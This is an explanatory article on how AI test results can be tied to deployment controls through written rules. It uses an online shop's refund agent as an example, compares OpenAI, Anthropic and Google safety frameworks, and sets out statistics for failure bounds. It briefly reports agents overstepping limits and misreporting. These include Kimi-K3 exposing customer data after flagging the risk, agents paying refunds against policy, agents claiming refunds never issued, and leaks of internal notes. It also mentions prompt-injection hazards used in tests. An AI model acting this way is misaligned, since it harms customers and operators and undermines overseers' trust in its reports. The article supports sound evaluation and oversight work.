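# How AI test results can set deployment controls, and how to write a policy that makes them do so

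## What does it mean for test results to control deployment?

Companies that build or use AI models test them before and after release. An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do, and by itself it produces only a score and a record. A test result controls deployment when a written rule, agreed before the test, ties the result to an action and software carries out that action. The action might be holding back a release, lowering a spending limit, sending some requests to a person for approval, or going back to an older model.

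Suppose an online shop runs its support desk on an AI agent, a language model that plans a step, carries it out with software tools, checks the result and plans again. The agent can read customer records and issue refunds up to a limit, and staff handle anything larger. It has worked tolerably for six months when a new model comes out with higher published scores and a lower price. The shop has to decide whether to switch, and whether the current refund limit suits the new model. It can't answer either question from the published scores, because the developer never tested the model with the shop's tools or refund policy.

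The shop needs its own test, and *trajectory-judge* (2026) contains a good pattern for one. Each trial sets up an invented customer, an order and a refund policy, and the agent must either pay what the policy allows or escalate the case to a person. Two of the six scenarios call for a refund, either in full or less a restocking fee. The other four call for escalation because the purchase is too old, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else, or the customer has already been refunded. Every case has one right answer, so a program can grade it. The test environment ignores what the agent writes to the customer, on the principle that messages affect only the customer.

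### The terms

Two different pieces of software are called a harness. The deployment harness is the software around a model in use. It gives the model its tools, permissions and limits, holds some actions until a person approves them, and monitors what happens. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, splits this software into a "harness" that turns the model's output into actions and a "scaffold" that supplies the tools. Here, "deployment harness" covers both. The evaluation harness runs the tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the software that hands out the tasks, records every step and grades the results.

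A control is a setting or mechanism in or around the deployment harness that limits, checks or stops what the model does, such as the shop's refund limit. A threshold is a level of capability or failure, fixed in advance, at which a policy requires an action. The shop might decide that if the agent pays more than one forbidden refund in 200 trials, every later refund will need staff approval. A gate is a point in the release process that a model cannot pass until it meets stated conditions. In the shop's case, the new model would not serve real customers until the team had run the 200 trials and confirmed that the controls worked.

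### One model in two harnesses

Anthropic's engineers write that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the harness can change the result. It tested 11 models in up to five deployment harnesses made for coding, using 212 software-engineering tasks that each contained a hazard, such as a malicious instruction in a project file. Programs then checked whether the harm had happened. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of the tasks within its ability when it ran in Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and on 77.0% when it ran in OpenAI's Codex. In both harnesses, it could complete 96.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks. The scoring is strict, since a task counts as harmful if even one of four runs causes harm, but the same rule applied to both harnesses.

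Codex's instructions may explain part of the difference. They tell the model to keep going until it has solved the problem, and Mini-SWE-agent has no such instructions. In one Codex run, a user asked another model, Kimi-K3, to make internal support files downloadable without a login. Kimi-K3 wrote in its reasoning that this would expose sensitive customer data and that it ought to pause. It then cited the harness's instruction to work autonomously, made the change and published it. In a second run of the same task, it stopped. The instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because a harness called Pi also lacks them and GLM-5.3 still caused harm there on 45.5% of tasks. Feng and colleagues also ran Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, with approval steps switched off, so their figures describe permissive set-ups and are weak evidence of how either product behaves under its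 strictest settings.

Harnesses do not always affect results this much. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models to questions that test for bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The models answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold. Two of the scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by less than a percentage point. The third, which splits each question among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, but it often lost the multiple-choice options, so some of that drop may be a measurement error. The averages also hid large changes in opposite directions. On identical sycophancy questions, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

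The average effects in this study may be so small because answering questions is very different from paying out money. Either way, an average over models does not predict how one model will behave in a particular harness, so the shop has to test that combination.

### The cycle

Seven steps lead from a test to a control and back to a test:

1. Test the model in its deployment harness.
2. Record the finding.
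3. Apply the written rule.
4. Change the control.
5. Check that the control works.
6. Watch the system in use.
7. Test again when something changes.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes the core of this process as a series of steps. A risk becomes a requirement with a threshold, the requirement becomes a test, and the result informs a decision to deploy the system, block it, reduce its autonomy, bring in a person or roll it back. Each step can fail in a different way.

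**Testing.** The shop tests the new model on invented customers in a copy of its own deployment harness, with the same tools, permissions and instructions. If it skips this, it relies on scores for a system it does not operate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how control over AI systems can fail, describes how control can weaken without any change in the model, for example when people trust a safeguard that nobody has tried with the permissions and components in use.

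A useful record of a test includes the model version, the harness settings, the number of trials and the full log of each failure. The number of trials matters because agents vary from run to run. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three trials in a row only about 42% of the time. The record also has to be based on outcomes, because an agent can write that it has issued a refund when the payments database shows none. El Filali and Bedar warn that without such a record, accountability comes to depend on informal judgement and justification after the fact. The shop also loses its baseline for the next model.

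**Applying the rule.** Suppose the agent paid three forbidden refunds in the 200 trials. Under the shop's rule, three failures are too many, and staff must approve every refund. Without a rule on forbidden refunds, someone eager to launch the new model could call the 1.5% failure rate small, and even an impartial person could not tell from the rate alone whether it was acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability assessments measure what a model can do and do not directly measure the risk it poses. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand how many failures the shop can tolerate, given the size of its refunds and its chances of getting money back.

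**Changing the control.** The approval step belongs in the deployment harness, where a payment cannot go through without it. An email to the support team does not enforce the step, and a sentence in the agent's instructions enforces it only some of the time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a program that checks a customer-service agent's actions against policy as it works, because prompts alone enforce such business rules unreliably. Even an agent that behaves well needs the control in software. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), some agents usually escalated an oversized refund correctly although no software capped the amount, so nothing would stop a worse model from paying it later.

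A control can be in place and still fail, for example if someone adds an approval step to the refund tool but forgets that the agent can also issue store credit. So the shop tests the control. Testers pose as customers and press the agent to pay, and an engineer sends a forbidden payment straight to the tool to see whether the software blocks it. Without these tests, the shop would be assuming that the control works because someone changed a setting.

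**Watching.** Tests cover only the cases someone thought of. DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, relays a CNBC report in which an IBM executive, Suja Viswesan, described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself. The account is third-hand and names no company, but the failure is plausible and would be hard to spot. A wrongful refund looks like any other refund in the log, and the customer who got it has no reason to complain. If nobody samples finished cases or tracks the daily refund total, the company may not notice the problem until it reviews its quarterly accounts.

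*Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls for retesting safeguards when a model is trained further, given a new tool, or built into a larger system. An organization that skips this step keeps controls that were set for a model it no longer runs. Those controls may be too loose, or so tight that they send staff hundreds of cases the new model would have handled correctly.

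### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The tests that feed the cycle measure three different properties, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best. The Frontier Model Forum places them before safeguards are added and lets testers use every available aid, because the results are meant to show which safeguards the model will need. A frontier developer might test whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, while the shop might test whether its agent could use the access it has to alter an order so that it qualifies for a refund.

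Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when it has the choice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* traces the distinction between ability and propensity to work by Shevlane and colleagues in 2023, and adds that proof of an ability reveals little about when a system will use it. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a refund task that tests propensity. The operator tells the agent not to disclose that a customer's refund was denied, and to say that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there. Any current model can write either an honest reply or the false one, and the test shows which it writes. Propensity also covers carelessness. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent's planning included a reminder to keep internal flags from the customer, but its reply cited the internal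 notes, including concerns about the customer's past refund behaviour.

Safeguard tests measure whether the controls in place still work when a user tries to get around them or the model makes a mistake. Their results are most directly relevant to the gate. A working refund cap limits how much the shop can lose on each payment even if the agent is careless, but if the cap is broken, the shop is safe only as long as the agent stays careful.

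Testers who mix up capability and propensity can mistake incompetence for safety. For example, an agent that never works out how to use the refund tool will issue no forbidden refunds. Feng and colleagues guarded against this by pairing every hazardous task with a harmless version, and they scored an agent's safety only on tasks whose harmless version it completed in all four attempts. The shop should expect the same problem when it upgrades its model, since a more capable model may act on tendencies that the old one lacked the skill to act on.

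### Developers and deployers

The shop is a deployer, an organisation that puts a model to use. OpenAI and Anthropic are developers, which build models, though they also deploy them in their own products, such as Codex and Claude Code. Developers and deployers both run the cycle, but by different means. A developer can retrain the model, restrict who may use it and protect its weights (the files that contain the trained model). Its main gate is the release. A deployer usually can't do any of these things, but it chooses the tools, limits and approval steps. Its gate comes when it switches real customers to the new model.

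The developer and the shop cannot do each other's testing. Gringras notes that the safety benchmarks in developers' published reports come from calling the model directly, without a deployment harness. The developer has never seen the shop's refund tool. The shop cannot find out for itself whether the model could help someone build a weapon, so it has to rely on the developer's findings or an outside tester's. Reid and colleagues therefore leave it to the deploying organisation to decide whether to deploy and which controls to apply.

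The developer's cycle took its present form in 2023, when METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework. The first framework appeared that September. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, most of them built around thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The deployer's cycle comes more from ordinary software engineering, where teams have long rerun a fixed set of tests on every change and held back any release that failed. El Filali and Bedar compare the repeat testing of models to these unit tests, and Anthropic recommends running evaluations on each change to an agent and each model upgrade. A conventional program usually gives the same answer to the same input, so one pass is enough, but an agent that passes a test once can fail the identical test the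 next time. A gate for agents therefore needs many trials and a stated failure rate that the organisation will accept.

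## How does a written policy tie a test result to an action?

Under the online shop's refund rule, staff take over the approvals if the agent fails too often. A frontier developer's safety framework has the same if-then form, but it deals with harms that nobody can try out in a copy of the system. A developer can't run 200 trials of a biological attack, so it has to describe beforehand what a dangerous model could do, choose tests that show how close a model is to that description, and decide which safeguards it will require once a model matches it.

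*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation SaferAI, describes the ideal rule as a pair of thresholds. Once a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching level. If the developer can't bring the safeguards to that level, it pauses development or deployment until it can.

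In practice, such a rule has six parts. The table compares the shop's version with the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) for models with "High" cybersecurity capability.

| Part | The shop | OpenAI, cybersecurity at High |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model (who could cause what harm, and how) | The agent pays refunds that the policy forbids | Attackers use the model to automate and multiply attacks on computer systems |
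| Threshold | More than one forbidden refund in 200 trials | The model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| Test | Invented customers in a copy of the deployment harness | Automated tests, followed by expert studies where the results need checking |
| Required safeguards | Staff approval for every refund | Security controls, protection against misuse before release, and protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
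| Decision | Switch to the new model, or wait | Release, test further, or add safeguards and change the conditions |
| Decision-maker | A manager whom the shop names | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |

Unlike the shop's threshold, which is a number of refunds it can count, OpenAI's threshold describes what a model could do in the world, and no single test measures that. So OpenAI also sets an "indicative threshold" for the tests, which is a score fixed in advance that suggests a model may have reached the capability. Somebody still has to decide whether a model with that score has the capability, and most of the argument about safety frameworks is about how much freedom that person should have.

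### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

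In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new agent, or if it could run the whole production cycle through connected equipment without a person. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

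Before deployment, OpenAI runs the automated tests on every model the framework covers. It tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with its best scaffolding, because a determined attacker would try equally hard. Even so, it treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to draw them out.

Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which might include laboratory studies, outside evaluators or red-teaming, in which experts act as attackers.

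If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, matches each with safeguards, presents evidence that the safeguards work, and estimates the risk that remains. For each safeguard, OpenAI also chooses a measure of effectiveness and the level it must reach. For a monitor that blocks requests for attack code, the measure could be the share of testers' attempts that it catches.

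The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designated person decides. That person can accept the residual risk and act without the group. The same office appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it, which is the main formal check on a chief executive who wants to launch.

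OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but does not publish in advance how effective they must be, and its framework's long list of possible safeguards is explicitly illustrative. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented version 2 as setting stronger requirements on this point. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, praised the framework's clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together, but objected that it set no level of assurance and so wasn't much of a commitment. The objection is fair, because although version 2 requires a good deal of evidence, an outsider can't tell from it what evidence would be too weak to pass.

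For Critical models, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework contains no such standard, because OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still using version 2 in August 2026, when its Astra model approached that level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already under way.

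No third version seems to have appeared by early December. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, sets out separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment, the areas that the August promise covered.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has moved further from the if-then form than OpenAI has. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4 and in force since 8 July, still contains thresholds, and there are four of them:

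- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- A model could stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- AI systems have so much access and independence that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
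- AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, above all in AI itself.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take itself and those it thinks the whole industry should take. It says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists are similar for the first weapons threshold. Anthropic will keep or improve its current protections, which include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), access controls, red-teaming and security for the model weights. The lists differ for new kinds of weapon. The industry list includes defences that even a well-resourced attacker would be unlikely to get past, with security at roughly the fourth level of a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend its current protections to more uses of the model and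 advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon.

Anthropic does not name the tests that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it doesn't think it can specify them in any detail yet. Instead, it promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Each report gives the test results, describes the safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model.

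The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide what to do about deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the Trust have to approve the decision only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that other developers' models pose much of the danger anyway.

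Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that a public reader could not judge its conclusions. The Trust may ask for a review at other times. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the decisions were good.

An outsider can therefore hold Anthropic to publishing its reasoning on time, but would have much more trouble identifying a test result that would oblige the company to stop.

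### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated to version 3.1 in April, bases its main thresholds on "critical capability levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research. The April version added lower "tracked" levels for significant risks that could arise earlier from weapons and from misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions.

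Google sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level and uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to that level. A model that reaches the threshold might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so staff study it more closely and draw up a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. If they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable, they may update the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable if the threshold was too sensitive, but it also lets Google move the threshold after a model has reached it, based on Google's own assessment.

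Models that reach a critical level need a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. To assess misuse risk, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often such misuse has happened, and what other public models can already do. If rivals' models are as capable and have few protections, Google treats the added risk from its own release as probably low. It concedes that its assessments will "often involve some level of subjective analysis".

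### Before internal use, before release and after

| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | At High, security controls during development; in cybersecurity, also safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. At Critical, safeguards during development or a halt | No published analysis beforehand. Within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than those already analysed, Anthropic publishes an analysis | Adequate security for the model weights. Safeguards for high-risk internal use at the research and misalignment levels, and none at the misuse levels |
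| Before release | Tests on every covered model, and from High upwards, safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Protection against weapons misuse at least as strong as at present, and a published analysis for a significantly more capable model | A capability assessment before a new frontier model's first release, with an exception for low-risk trials; at a critical level, a safety case |
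| After release | A review of the safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they are failing | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also records lapses and changes in safeguards | Monitoring, and a further assessment if a later version's new abilities could undermine the original case for release |

The companies differ most over internal use. A model can do damage before customers can use it if somebody steals the weights or the model misuses access that staff have given it. OpenAI's written policy is the strictest on internal use, at least in cybersecurity. Google seems to reason that misuse mostly requires outside users, so it relies on keeping the weights secure until release. Anthropic's policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant decisions, but the public learns about an internal model afterwards.

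None of the three sets a figure for the residual risk it would accept. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google whether the risk is "acceptable", and Anthropic whether the benefits justify it. Figures in a spreadsheet could be enough to overrule the shop's manager, but it is hard to imagine a test result that would be enough to overrule a chief executive under any of these rules, except possibly OpenAI's halt at Critical.

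### When the tests cannot settle the question

Test results close to a threshold are often unclear. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, after several days of tests on Astra, the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. Although OpenAI had not established that Astra was Critical, it tightened security and paused any internal work on Astra that fell short of the new controls. Later tests confirmed the designation, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported their result on 1 September.

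If a rule applies only once someone has shown that a model is dangerous, weak tests and a tight schedule both favour release. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the developer has to act unless it can show that the model is below the danger threshold. This suits tests that measure a lower bound on capability, because a model's failure at a task is poor evidence that nobody could get it to succeed.

A missed alarm is also much worse than a needless one, because it could lead to the severe harm that the framework exists to prevent, while a needless alarm wastes some weeks of a developer's work. Suppose, for illustration, that a missed alarm is 99 times as bad as a needless one. Acting is then the better choice whenever there is more than a 1% chance that the model has crossed the line.

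OpenAI's framework commits the company to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. This is less strict than requiring that work whenever the company "cannot rule out" a crossing, which the framework does not list as a trigger. Anthropic once used the stricter approach. From October 2024, its policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, according to the changelog in the current version. Google's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose by building a margin into the tests.

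Caution of this kind gets harder to use as models improve. Tests that used to clearly rule out a danger stop doing so, and eventually a developer may be unable to rule out any. It then has to either keep every new model under the strictest controls or accept weaker evidence for ruling out a danger. If the policy doesn't define what evidence is enough, the people under pressure to release the model will decide.

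### How much do the frameworks commit companies to?

In a SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the study gives a score, the supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees can find the exact point of disagreement.

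Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

The study compares what companies have written, which may be more or less than what they do, with criteria from industries that have decades of practice behind their rules. Its scoring also involves judgement, and it checks whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. The figures therefore don't show that companies deal with only a fifth of the risk. The 51% is more useful because it includes only commitments that some AI company has already published.

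A company that combined its peers' best practices would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%. Only Anthropic documented a role resembling an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Appointing a risk officer and involving internal auditors are ordinary corporate arrangements that companies can adopt without a scientific breakthrough.

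By contrast, even the best practices combined would earn only 28% for risk analysis, the part of the study that contains the if-then thresholds. A company that wanted to improve its thresholds would therefore find little worth copying. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

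The study dates from 2025, before the current versions of Anthropic's and Google's policies. Anthropic's 34% therefore applies to an older policy that made firmer commitments about when to stop.

### Can a company rewrite the rule as a model approaches it?

A threshold fixed in advance is supposed to bind people who will later want to release a model. If the same people can change the threshold, they may follow it only while it is convenient. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but developers still write those frameworks.

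In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause catastrophic harm until it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to this regardless of what its rivals do.

The company reasons that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, which is the purpose of the Risk Reports.

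Some conditional promises remain. Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, it will delay until it at least matches them. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. Neither promise to delay applies in a close race against a careless rival, when stopping would weaken Anthropic's competitive position the most.

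Whether this was a loss depends partly on what the old promise was for. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, says one aim was to create a "forcing function", meaning that a company that had publicly tied its next model to certain safeguards would have a strong reason to build them in time. Anthropic now hopes to get the same effect from a published safety roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

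GovAI, which researches AI governance, concluded in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints was on balance better than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow. It also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account.

The argument about rivals also counts against Anthropic. A company that keeps training to avoid falling behind gives its competitors the same motive, which intensifies the race it cites as its reason for dropping the promise.

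Version 3.0 removed a real restraint only if Anthropic would have kept the old promise when doing so required a large sacrifice. Otherwise, the new version gave up little except a false assurance. Nobody can know which is true, because Anthropic made the change before the situation it feared had arisen.

Anthropic then revised its thresholds three times between April and July. In May it rewrote the one for new chemical and biological weapons to track the threat more closely. The other two revisions concerned automated research. A model now meets that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple over some period, for a combined ninefold gain (3 ×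 3). At double speed, the same period would bring two such gains, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

AI tools might make research dramatically faster than it would be without them while other obstacles grow, so that overall progress stays level or slows. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady trend may simply continue. That argument is reasonable, but the same threshold determines which models count as "highly capable", so it also governs the promises to delay and the compulsory outside review. Excluding this case makes both less likely to apply to a company whose models already do much of its research.

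OpenAI has loosened a rule too. Its first framework, which OpenAI (2023) published that December, rated models from low to critical and allowed release only if the rating after safeguards was medium or below. Version 2 allows the release of High models if their safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI explains that rerunning the capability tests on a safeguarded model was a flawed method. This is largely right, since identity checks on users can lower the risk without making the model less capable. The new rule fits the problem better, but release of a High model now depends on a judgement about whether its safeguards are sufficient, rather than on a rating.

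Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The reasoning, similar to Anthropic's, is that strict safeguards at one company prevent less harm once a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere.

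The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it is easy to be more protective than a company with almost no safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risk against one another, standards could weaken across the industry. Each could lower its standards slightly and cite another company's reduction as justification. Anthropic's requirement for board and Trust approval makes it harder to do this quickly. OpenAI's clause requires a public admission but no special approval of that kind.

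OpenAI's handling of Astra only partly supports the objection. The company did not invoke the clause about rivals in its August and September announcements, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. But it applied the instruction to "halt further development" only to work that did not meet its new controls. That complied with the rule only if those controls counted as the missing Critical standard, and OpenAI also judged whether they did.

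Stelling and colleagues recommend change logs with reasons, so that outsiders can tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment. Anthropic publishes one, so anyone can see how it changed the research threshold in July. But a log cannot stop a company from weakening a rule the week before a launch. Judging each model under the version of the policy in force when its tests began would be a firmer protection, but neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's includes this rule.

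## How strong must a test result be before a rule acts on it?

The shop's rule requires staff approval if the agent pays more than one forbidden refund in 200 trials. An agent's behavior varies from run to run, so the count depends partly on luck. The rule can therefore pass an agent that is too error-prone to work alone, or require approval for one that would have done no harm.

The shop can work out how likely each error is before it runs any trials. Suppose the shop considers an agent unsafe if it pays a forbidden refund in 1% of cases, and safe if it does so in 0.1%. The table gives the chance that an agent passes under the current rule and two alternatives.

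| True rate of forbidden refunds | At most 1 in 200 (current rule) | None in 200 | At most 4 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 37% | 44% |
| 1% | 40% | 13% | 3% |
| 2% | 9% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The current rule passes an unsafe agent 40% of the time. If the shop tolerates no failures, that figure falls to 13%, but the shop then blocks a safe agent 18% of the time instead of 2%. With only 200 trials, it can reduce one error rate only by increasing the other. A test with 1,000 trials reduces both but costs five times as much.

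Which error is worse depends on the consequences of each. A needless approval step takes some of the shop's staff time, while a careless agent loses money every day until someone notices. Developers face the same choice with their classifiers. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two explains that Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable because the model had become better at cyberattacks, and accepted that the classifiers would therefore block some harmless requests.

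The policy should settle this preference before the test, for the same reason it sets the threshold in advance. "Two in 200 is only 1%" is a fair argument while the shop is choosing the limit, but after that it usually comes from people who want to launch.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose the new agent gets through every trial without a forbidden refund. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because an agent that seldom fails will often pass a short test. If p is the chance of failure in one run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

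(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. For a business that handles 10,000 cases a day, a 1% failure rate means 100 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, but 300 runs aren't enough evidence to count on that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the business would need 30,000 clean runs. For a disaster that nobody could accept even once in a million runs, it would need three million, so counting clean runs can't show that the risks safety frameworks deal with are acceptably low.

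The 3/n bound also rests on three assumptions that real tests often break. First, the runs must be independent draws from the cases the agent will meet. The refund test described earlier has six scenarios, so 300 runs would repeat each one 50 times. Those repeats can't reveal whether the agent mishandles a seventh kind of case, such as a refund for a gift that someone else bought. Second, the grader must catch every failure. If it misses one in five, the bound after 300 clean runs rises from 1% to 1.25%. Third, the model, its instructions and its tools must stay the same after the test.

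The hardest assumption to meet is that the test cases resemble real use, because small differences can change the results a great deal. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a study of tests in which people may use AI, reports that on one task a model left in a fault that a careful person would remove in nine runs out of ten. When the researchers added six facts that closed gaps in the materials, the model left the fault in only four runs out of ten, although the added facts didn't change what a person had to do. When they gave the model the material piece by piece, it left the fault in all ten runs. Ten runs per version is a small sample, but luck alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between four and ten.

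A real customer who finds a story that gets a forbidden refund will use it again and may post it online, so the failure rate in use can rise above any rate the shop measured.

### Acting on the bound

A rule based on the average failure rate treats no failures in 20 runs the same as no failures in 3,000, even though the upper bounds on the true failure rate are 14% and 0.1%. Such a rule also rewards teams for testing less. An agent with a 2% failure rate has a two-in-three chance of getting through 20 runs without a failure, so a team could improve its chance of passing by keeping the test short. If the rule uses the upper bound instead, a short test can't pass, and the people who want the launch have a reason to run more trials.

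Each failure raises the upper bound. The shop's rule allows one forbidden refund in 200 trials. That is an observed rate of 0.5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.4%. With three in 200, the observed rate is 1.5% and the bound is 3.8%. The shop could instead require staff to approve every refund unless the 95% upper bound on the rate of forbidden refunds is below 1%. The agent could then pass with no failures in about 300 trials, one failure in 473 or two failures in 628. This is a "cannot rule out" rule with a numerical threshold, because the approval step stays until the evidence rules out a rate of 1% or more.

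The shop also has to fix the number of trials in advance and count every attempt. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-run test that allows no failures. If the team may rerun the test, the agent has a 22% chance of passing within five attempts. A team that repairs the agent after a failure has a new system, which needs a fresh set of trials.

The 95% confidence level is also a choice. At 99%, the bound after a clean test is about 4.6/n, so the shop would need about 460 clean runs instead of 300.

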